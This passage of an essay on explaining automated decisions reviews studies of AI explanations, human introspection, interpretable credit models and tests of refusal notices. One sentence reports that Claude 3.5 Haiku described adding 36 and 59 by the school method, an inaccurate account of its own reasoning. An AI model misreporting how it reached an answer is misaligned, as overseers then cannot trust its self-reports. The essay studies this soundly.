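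Seeing a formula with only two features helped people predict its output. But they followed its good estimates no more closely than people who saw only the output of a formula with eight features. After four experiments with 3,800 people in total, the researchers suspected that the formula overloaded people with information and distracted them from the apartment's strange layout. When a note pointed out that the apartment was unusual, the difference between the groups essentially disappeared.

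This is consistent with the case for readable models in medicine, because the doctors who questioned the asthma rule were experts looking for faults in a model, while these participants were laypeople trying to price a series of apartments. But it suggests that a loan officer using a points table to get through 40 files quickly may not spot a bad score.

Explanations in fluent prose have the same weakness. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) showed 320 people GPT-4o's predictions of whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned above a certain income. Some saw only the prediction, and others also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. People's accuracy did not differ significantly between these groups. Those who saw neutral explanations followed the predictions more often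 than those who saw no explanation, and the increase was at least as large for wrong predictions as for right ones.

The pattern also appeared in a field experiment described in Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Future of Decision-Making*. In it, 72 experts and 156 other people screened 48 entries in a health competition, some of them with recommendations from GPT-4. The screeners were more likely to follow a recommendation that came with written reasons. According to iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, a later version of the paper on the experiment found that the reasons could stop people from overriding recommendations they would otherwise have recognized as flawed. Explanations had also done little to protect the doctors in the experiment with biased models.

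### What the combined studies show

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies. In the comparison of advice with and without explanations, which included 7,706 participants, explanations improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). If people's accuracy on a task has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, that is a gain of 0.9 percentage points. The effect was 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero, in the studies with the lowest risk of bias and 0.28 in those with the highest, so the average may overstate the benefit. The type of explanation (feature attribution, counterfactual or similar example) made no significant difference.

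Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, report a more favorable result from 420 papers on generative AI. Compared with working alone, people improved more with AI's help when the AI gave explanations. But the finding comes from an exploratory comparison between studies that also differed in other ways, and AI agents carried out the review with only limited human checks. On average, people working with AI still did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone.

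Explanations might help more if people could learn when to believe them. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-analyzed 74 earlier studies, comparing those that told participants the correct answer after each case with those that didn't. When people got explanations without this feedback, they and the software together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. With both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better, but this estimate is based on only 24 results, and the true difference could be zero.

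None of the 74 studies varied the feedback itself, so something else about them may explain the difference. Feedback is also not sufficient, since Bansal and colleagues gave it after every answer and still found no benefit from explanations over showing the software's confidence. Lenders also get little feedback. A loan officer may wait years to learn whether a borrower defaults, and never learns whether an applicant she refused would have repaid.

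People may gain a lot from using explanations better. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-analyzed two earlier experiments, on deceptive texts and on reviews. It estimates that people could have raised their accuracy by roughly 10% and 15% over using the software's prediction alone, mostly by getting more out of the texts themselves.

Some decision-makers would rather not see the explanation. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) had people act as loan officers for real $10,000 loans, with access to an AI model's predictions of default. When explanations revealed that the model penalized women or non-white borrowers, people were more likely to override it. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. This avoidance weakened when the explanations appeared to be purely financial. If a lender ties its officers'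 pay to repayment and makes explanations optional, few officers may open them.

Overriding an automated decision does not always improve it. Texas McCombs' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes a study in which software used short biographies to predict whether each person was a teacher or a professor. People overrode the predictions 4.5 percentage points more often when the explanation highlighted words such as "he" or "she" instead of words about the job. These overrides were no more accurate than the others. People reacted to a sign of bias but could not tell which predictions the bias had made wrong.

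### Causes that people cite for their own choices

Loan officers, doctors and judges also have to explain their own decisions. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, collected evidence that people are often wrong about what influenced their decisions. In one experiment, 52 shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers picked the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair. They explained their choice by qualities such as the knit. Nobody mentioned position, and when asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them.

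In another experiment, students read a passage from a novel in which a baby drowns, some of them in a version with certain paragraphs removed. Removing the paragraphs made no detectable difference to how moving students found the passage, yet most of those who read them said the paragraphs had added to its effect. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often infer their reasons from common beliefs about what influences such reactions, as an outsider would. Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to have done something similar when it said that it had added 36 and 59 by the method taught in school.

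Critics replied that the experiments were an unfair test. Smith and Miller (1978) pointed out that the researchers found these influences by comparing many people, while each participant saw only one version. Newell and Shanks (2014) questioned whether position caused the shoppers' choices. Suppose a shopper examines the stockings from left to right and prefers the latest pair whenever it seems no worse than the one before. She picks the rightmost pair, but she is correct to deny that she chose it for its position. If she says she chose it for its knit, she is still wrong, because all four pairs had the same knit.

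Ericsson and Simon (1980) argued that people can report fairly well what they are thinking while they solve a problem, but may fill gaps with guesses when asked afterwards why they did something. A loan officer's notes from the review are therefore better evidence of her reasons than a letter she writes a week later. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people often name the right cause when it is obvious, so an officer who refuses an applicant with no income probably knows why.

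Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) got people to explain choices they hadn't made. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials they used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked why the person had chosen it. People detected no more than 26% of the swaps. In many of the other cases they gave reasons without hesitation, and some of these, such as praise for the woman's earrings, fitted only the photograph they had rejected. The reasons for swapped choices sounded much like those for real ones.

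Researchers call this choice blindness. People had little reason to be suspicious in the face experiment, because a preference between two strangers' faces is weak and nothing depended on it. But Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) found something similar with moral opinions. They secretly reversed two of the statements that 160 people had rated in a survey, and 69% accepted at least one of the reversals as their own view. Both experiments show that a person can sincerely defend, in detail, a decision that wasn't hers, so her sincerity is poor evidence that her reasons are true. Neither experiment measures how often people's ordinary reasons are false.

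Professional training doesn't remove the problem. The federal judges who were swayed by the general's character didn't mention it in their written reasons. They may have left it out deliberately or not known that it had influenced them.

### The charge of a double standard

If people can't reliably give true reasons for their decisions, it may seem unfair to demand them from machines. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) makes this argument. Nobody can inspect a judge's brain, and the public accepts an explanation in terms of the facts and aims the judge considered. Zerilli and colleagues think that requiring software to reveal its inner workings holds it to a standard no human decision-maker meets. They would ask software for roughly the kind of explanation that people give each other.

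This is a good objection to demands that a lender publish every weight in its neural network, which would help Marta no more than a scan of a loan officer's brain. It is a weaker objection to the American rules on loan refusals. Regulation B requires the true reasons for a refusal whether a loan officer or a model made the decision, but a regulator can check a model's reasons much more thoroughly than a loan officer's.

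The main reply to Zerilli and colleagues depends on that difference. A tester can rerun a model on Marta's file with one factor changed, and the first run won't affect the second, whereas a loan officer would remember the file. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* that discrimination can therefore be easier to detect in algorithms than in people, provided the law secures access to the model and its data.

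Researchers can run a version of this test on people, but only at the group level. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent nearly 5,000 invented résumés to American employers and assigned the names at random. Résumés with typically white names got about 50% more callbacks than those with typically black names. This is strong evidence about the employers as a group, but it can't establish why a particular employer ignored a particular applicant.

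The reply doesn't help if the lender keeps the model secret or has replaced it since the decision. Rerunning the models also can't distinguish Alice's two banks, because they make identical decisions. But where someone can rerun the model, it is reasonable to hold it to a standard that no human could meet.

Scale is a separate reason for stricter treatment. Suppose one loan officer decides 1,000 applications a year and a model decides 400,000. If the officer distrusts graduates of Marta's university, a colleague may still approve the next one. A model with the same bias would take points off all of them, so carefully checking its reasons protects far more people for the same effort. The same argument applies to a written policy that a bank's managers draw up and hundreds of officers follow, because it can do as much damage, but not to a small program that ranks six applicants for a flat.

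People can also be questioned and held responsible, but this seems to give human decision-makers only a limited advantage. A manager can ask a loan officer why she refused Marta and approved a colleague with the same income. Her answer commits her, because she will look unfair if she ignores it in the next case, and the bank can discipline her if she lied. The threat of punishment deters dishonest reasons but does little about sincere mistakes, such as those made by people in the choice blindness experiments. More questions may only produce more invented detail. When software decides, the lender is still responsible for the letter it sends.

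Some laws on automated decisions apply the opposite double standard. Article 22 of the GDPR and California's rules can stop applying once a person genuinely reviews the software's output. Human review may well improve the decision, but the reasons then depend partly on the reviewer's own account of what moved her, which nobody can check by rerunning her judgment. The applicant may also lose the right to an explanation under those rules.

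## Ways to obtain a reason that is true

The surest way for a lender to give Marta the true reason for her refusal is to make the decision with a model its staff can read. A lender that keeps a complex model can still test the reasons it sends out, state the limits of its advice, and keep records that let others check the reasons and the advice.

### Models that supply their own reasons

Rudin argues that organizations should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black-box ones. If an explanation method agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong for one person in ten, and nobody knows which people got the wrong explanation.

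Her main example is a list of rules for predicting whether someone will be arrested within two years:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offenses, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offenses, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On data from Broward County, the rule list was about as accurate as COMPAS. The reason for a prediction is the first rule that applies. A 22-year-old with two prior offenses can see that his age and record both counted, and he can check the record for errors. He can also see that his sex made no difference, which Loomis could not tell from COMPAS.

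A program called CORELS found this list by minimizing

$$\text{share of wrong predictions} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}$$

If *λ* is 0.01, the program adds a rule only when the rule cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. The search took less than a minute on this data.

A points card works similarly. Chi and Birbil (2026), in *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit*, built one from the records of 150,000 borrowers. More points mean a higher risk of serious late payment.

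| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Share of credit limit in use, to the nearest tenth | 10 × the share |
| Any earlier late payment | 9 |
| Eight or more open loans and credit lines | 1 |
| At least one real estate loan | −1 |
| Aged 52 or older | −2 |

The predicted risk is 2.8% for people with 9 points or fewer and 14% for those with 10 to 14 points. Suppose a lender refuses everyone with 10 points or more. A 45-year-old who uses 60% of her limit, once paid late, and has ten accounts and a mortgage gets 6 + 9 + 1 − 1 = 15 points. She would get the loan with 6 points if she had never paid late, or with 9 points if she used less than 5% of her limit. The lender still has to choose a comparison group to rank her two problems, but it doesn't have to estimate how much each one counted.

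With an additive model, such as the one that showed the asthma pattern, the lender reads each feature's contribution off its curve. If the model also includes the joint effect of two features, the lender can name the pair as the reason. For example, it could write that a short credit history combined with high card use counted against the applicant. A Shapley calculation would divide that joint effect between the two features.

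*How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) points out that rule lists, decision trees and additive models become harder to follow as they grow. An additive model with 80 curves still gives Marta an exact reason, but hardly anyone could keep all 80 in mind and notice that two of them make little sense together.

### What readable models cost in accuracy

Chi and Birbil compared their cards with other models, including XGBoost, which combines many decision trees and is hard to read. The table also includes a logistic regression that drops weak factors. The figures are AUCs, the share of pairs each model ranked correctly, on data it had not seen.

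| Data | People | Points card | Logistic regression | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 150,000 | 0.841 | 0.838 | 0.839 |
| Heart disease | 303 | 0.819 | 0.897 | 0.892 |
| Breast tumors | 683 | 0.985 | 0.995 | 0.992 |
| Masses on mammograms | 961 | 0.845 | 0.848 | 0.845 |

On the heart disease data, the card did much worse than XGBoost but the regression did not, although results varied a lot with so few patients. A poor result from one readable model is therefore weak evidence that the task needs a black box. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. For yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a borrower will default, no method was consistently best, and the best method couldn't be predicted from a dataset's characteristics. A lender therefore has to try several, and the methods that search for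 the smallest models take much longer to train.

The credit result probably makes the card look more competitive than it is, because every model received simplified data, such as whether a borrower was at least 52 instead of her exact age. XGBoost is good at using the detail this removed. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) cites a less favorable benchmark from 2015, in which Lessmann and colleagues compared 41 methods on several credit datasets. Models that combine many simpler ones gained a consistent 3 to 5 AUC points. A four-point gain means ranking four more pairs in every hundred correctly, which is worth a lot to a large lender and to reliable borrowers whom a cruder model would refuse.

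Newer additive models may have closed much of this gap. Billa and colleagues describe *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) as strong evidence against the supposed conflict between accuracy and interpretability. However, *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose accuracy where many features interact strongly. The loss seems small on many tabular datasets but noticeable on some, so a lender should measure it on its own records. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with a simple model and recording what each increase in complexity adds.

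Rudin replies that a comparison on a fixed dataset misses the main benefit of a readable model. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, different algorithms differed by at most 1% on the same data. Because the team could interpret the results, it found and corrected errors in the data, which improved the predictions much more. That is a good argument for building a readable model first, but a lender could then train a black box on the corrected data.

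Lenders can also keep a complex model and restrict it. Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, applied rules to models made of many decision trees, such as that a higher debt ratio must never lower the predicted risk. On more than a million loans, this cut AUC by about 0.1%. On about 10,500 Polish companies, with 41 of 64 features restricted, it cut AUC by 2.4% and made the error in the predicted probabilities 12.9% larger. The restricted model is still hard to read, but if an applicant is told that their debt ratio is too high, lowering it alone can't raise their predicted risk.

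Rudin suggests banning black-box models from some high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. Her weaker proposal would make organizations report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. This fits the mixed evidence better, because it would show how much accuracy, if any, a secret or complex model adds in each case. Neither proposal would remove the commercial obstacle, which is that interpretable models take skill to build, but a company can't easily charge for each use of three rules that anyone can copy.

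### Readable models with bad ingredients

According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, Earnest's first model for refinancing student loans was a scorecard whose factors and weights people had chosen. The default rate at an applicant's school had its own subscore, so staff could have seen from the scorecard that it counted. They would have needed data on applicants' race to see whom it hurt, and the office alleged that Earnest never tested its models for unequal effects on different racial groups.

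The office also alleged that Earnest designed a later model, at least in part, to reproduce decisions made under the earlier one. A model designed this way can inherit a proxy even if nobody intends it to. If the new model no longer uses the school's default rate, it may rely on other features that lead to the same refusals, and a faithful notice would then list those features.

A readable model also applies its rules to whatever is in the file. If the lender has the wrong university for Marta, the points table will give her a wrong score and a faithful reason for it. Because the reason names the university, she can at least find the mistake. A problem in the records used to build the model would be harder for her to correct. Arrest records, for example, depend on where police patrol as well as on who commits crimes. A rule about prior offenses can be challenged in court on that ground, but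 someone still has to raise the objection and produce the evidence.

### A test for a lender's notices

A lender or regulator can measure how often the stated reasons are true by changing them and rerunning the model:

1. Draw 400 refusal notices at random and rerun each file on the version of the model that decided it. If the old scores don't come back, fix the records before going further.
2. Replace each stated factor with its typical value among applicants who just passed, and hold the other factors fixed.
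3. Count the reason as passing if the score improves by at least a set amount, such as 10 points. If it fails, try again with the other problems in the file corrected, because an applicant with both a bankruptcy and no job may need both changes.
4. Change each unstated factor in the same way, and note any that improves the score more than a stated one.
5. Correct all the stated factors together and see whether the refusal becomes an approval.

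At Marta's lender, applicants who barely pass average 190 points for income and 145 for university. Replacing her income points with that average lowers her score from 580 to 570, so the reason in her letter fails. Replacing her university points instead raises her score to 635, so a letter that gave her university as the reason would have passed every step.

The results for all 400 notices might look like this:

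| Test | Notices that pass | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Every stated reason improves the score | 340 (85%) | A stated reason is false |
| No unstated factor improves it more | 292 (73%) | The notice leaves out a main reason |
| Correcting all stated reasons reverses the refusal | 120 (30%) | The notice is poor advice, though it may be true |

The first pass rate has a 95% margin of error of

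$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.85 \times 0.15}{400}} \approx 0.035$$

If the lender sent 20,000 refusals that year, about 2,300 to 3,700 of them contained a reason that would fail. The low figure in the last row is less alarming, because an applicant far below the threshold can get four true reasons and still need to correct a fifth problem.

The tester should choose the replacement values before seeing any results. Replacing Marta's payment record with a perfect one would add 10 points to her score, but replacing it with the typical record of someone who just passed would subtract 20, so "late payment" passes only with the perfect record.

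The tester also needs a method other than the one that produced the reasons. According to an opinion piece in American Banker, most lenders find their reasons by removing one variable at a time, or replacing it with its median, and measuring the change in the score. If the tester repeats the same replacement, nearly every reason will pass, whether or not the method suits the model. Lenders can use similar tests to choose an explanation tool. FinRegLab's *Explainability and Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) concludes that lenders can evaluate these tools systematically without knowing the true reasons.

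Changing one factor can create a file that no applicant could have. Suppose someone owes $4,800 on a card with a $5,000 limit, so she uses 96% of it. If the tester changes only the percentage, to 30%, it no longer matches the balance, and the model's score may mean little. The tester should instead lower the balance to $1,500 and recalculate the percentage. The notice should then name balance and percentage used as a group. Other combinations, such as a student with a surgeon's income, are possible but unlikely. The tester can discard these but should report how many, because a pass rate is less reassuring if half the cases are missing.

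### Advice with its limits attached

A reason can pass all these tests today and no longer hold by the time the applicant has acted on it. The 32-year-old whose bank told her to raise her balance from $4,000 to $14,000, for example, would need two years to do so. Günther and colleagues designed their explanation cards to state where such advice holds.

In their notation, *f* is the model's score, *t* is the score needed for approval, *x*₀ is the applicant's file and *x*<sub>C</sub> is that file with the advised change. A card can report three conditions.

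| Condition | What must be true | What the applicant learns |
|---|---|---|
| Stability of the counterfactual | *f*(*x*) ≥ *t* for every file in a stated range around *x*<sub>C</sub> | How much else can change before she reapplies |
| Monotonicity | *f*(*x*) stays at or above *t* however far a named feature rises | Whether more savings are always at least as good |
| Stability around the input | *f*(*x*) < *t* ≤ *f*(*x* + *x*<sub>C</sub> − *x*₀) for every file in a stated range around *x*₀ | Which similar people would be refused and could follow the same advice |

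Suppose the bank's model approves people under 35 who earn $45,000 to $60,000 and have at least $14,000. The applicant will still qualify at 34 with an income of $55,000. If the age limit were 33, she would learn from the card, before she started saving, that she would be too old. A friend with $3,000 who followed the advice to save $10,000 would end up $1,000 short.

In the South German Credit example, the model advises an applicant to save 100 marks. The card lists changes that would not affect this advice, such as different housing, and changes that might invalidate it, such as a new job or more dependents. It also shows that the model rejects similar applicants under 26.5 who have no checking account and less than 100 marks in savings, and gives them the same advice. If the applicant knows someone like this who got the loan, she has grounds to ask whether the bank treated her differently.

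Günther and colleagues calculated these limits from a decision tree. Each question on the path to an approval limits one feature, and together the limits define the range in which the advice holds. To find who else could use the advice, they shifted that range back by the advised change and kept the part where the model currently refuses people.

A card is easy to compute for a single tree, though a small tree may be readable without one. A bank that combines hundreds of trees needs a card more but will find it harder to compute. It could restrict the model as Koklev did, which would make it easier to promise that further savings won't hurt. The advice may also hold only within a tiny range, though the applicant is better off knowing that.

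Nobody has yet tested whether applicants understand the cards. A card describes only the current model, so the applicant can't rely on it for two years unless the bank promises to honor it after an update. The easiest route to approval may not involve the main reason for the refusal, so a card should accompany the notice of reasons rather than replace it.

The researchers designed a card for doctors that shows the SHAP values of a patient and 50 similar patients. Two dotted lines mark the largest and smallest change in the prediction when only age varies. If the lines are far apart, the doctor knows not to infer the effect of age from the SHAP values.

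### Records and access

None of these tests can distinguish Alice's two banks, because the banks make identical decisions. A record of each step would distinguish them. If the log of the Old Boys' Club Bank shows that it rejected Alice before requesting her credit report, her credit can't be the reason.

Earnest's settlement is a good guide to what a lender should keep. It requires the company to keep records of each application, as well as an inventory of its models, with their parameters, training data and dates of use, and of its automatic refusal rules, with their thresholds and dates. A similar inventory at Marta's lender would let an investigator find the model in use on the day she applied.

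Storing such records costs little compared with the staff time needed to maintain them, and a lender can't reconstruct them later if it has overwritten the model. The records can show which rule or model led to a refusal, but explaining why a neural network produced a particular score still requires a readable model or the tests above.

Someone outside the company also has to be able to use the records. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office can demand Earnest's underlying data on the state's consumers to check that the lender is complying. This access lets a regulator test notices without making the company publish its model. It works only if the regulator has people who can run the tests. Even then, a sample of a few hundred notices will probably miss an error that affects one applicant in 5,000.

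### Review and outcome monitoring

A human reviewer can correct a decision even when nobody can explain it. Reviewers are most useful when an applicant has relevant facts that the model never received. If an applicant's late payments all happened during a month in the hospital, a reviewer can take that into account.

The reviewer needs to know which factors the model used, or she may count one twice or not at all. Rudin notes that COMPAS scores don't depend on the seriousness of the current crime and suspects that many judges are unaware of this. A judge who assumes the score already accounts for seriousness may give it too little weight.

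The reviewer must also have the authority to overturn the decision and must record her reasons when she does. The state alleged that Earnest's underwriters had no set practice for recording overrides, that they could give better terms to someone with a job at a top law firm, and that internal messages discussed individual underwriters' biases. A lender should therefore track how often each reviewer overturns decisions, and for whom. If reviewers overturn none of 1,000 refusals, the review probably doesn't give applicants a real second chance.

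When no one can obtain a faithful reason, an organization can still check whether its decisions turn out well. Some writers on medicine prefer such checks to explanations anyway. Checking is harder for a lender than for a hospital, because the lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. It could approve 500 randomly chosen applicants who scored just below the threshold and track whether they repay. If they default no more often than people just above the threshold, the lender is refusing good borrowers. With a larger sample, it could check whether graduates of Marta's university default more often than others with the same income and payment record.

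Such a trial costs the lender money when the loans fail, and it takes years. It also can't show why Marta was refused, so an American lender can't offer it in place of the reasons the law requires.

| Remedy | Use it serves best | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable model | Correcting wrong data and contesting the decision | It may rest on a proxy or lose some accuracy |
| Changing the stated factors | Finding false notices and hidden discrimination | It can't separate procedures that give identical decisions |
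| Explanation card | Learning what to change | It expires with the model and may omit the main reason |
| Records open to a regulator or court | Contesting the decision and exposing discrimination | They don't explain a complex model's score |
| Human review with power to overturn | Contesting a decision that ignored relevant facts | Nobody can rerun the reviewer's judgment |
| Outcome monitoring | Exposing errors and discrimination across many cases | It gives the individual no reason |
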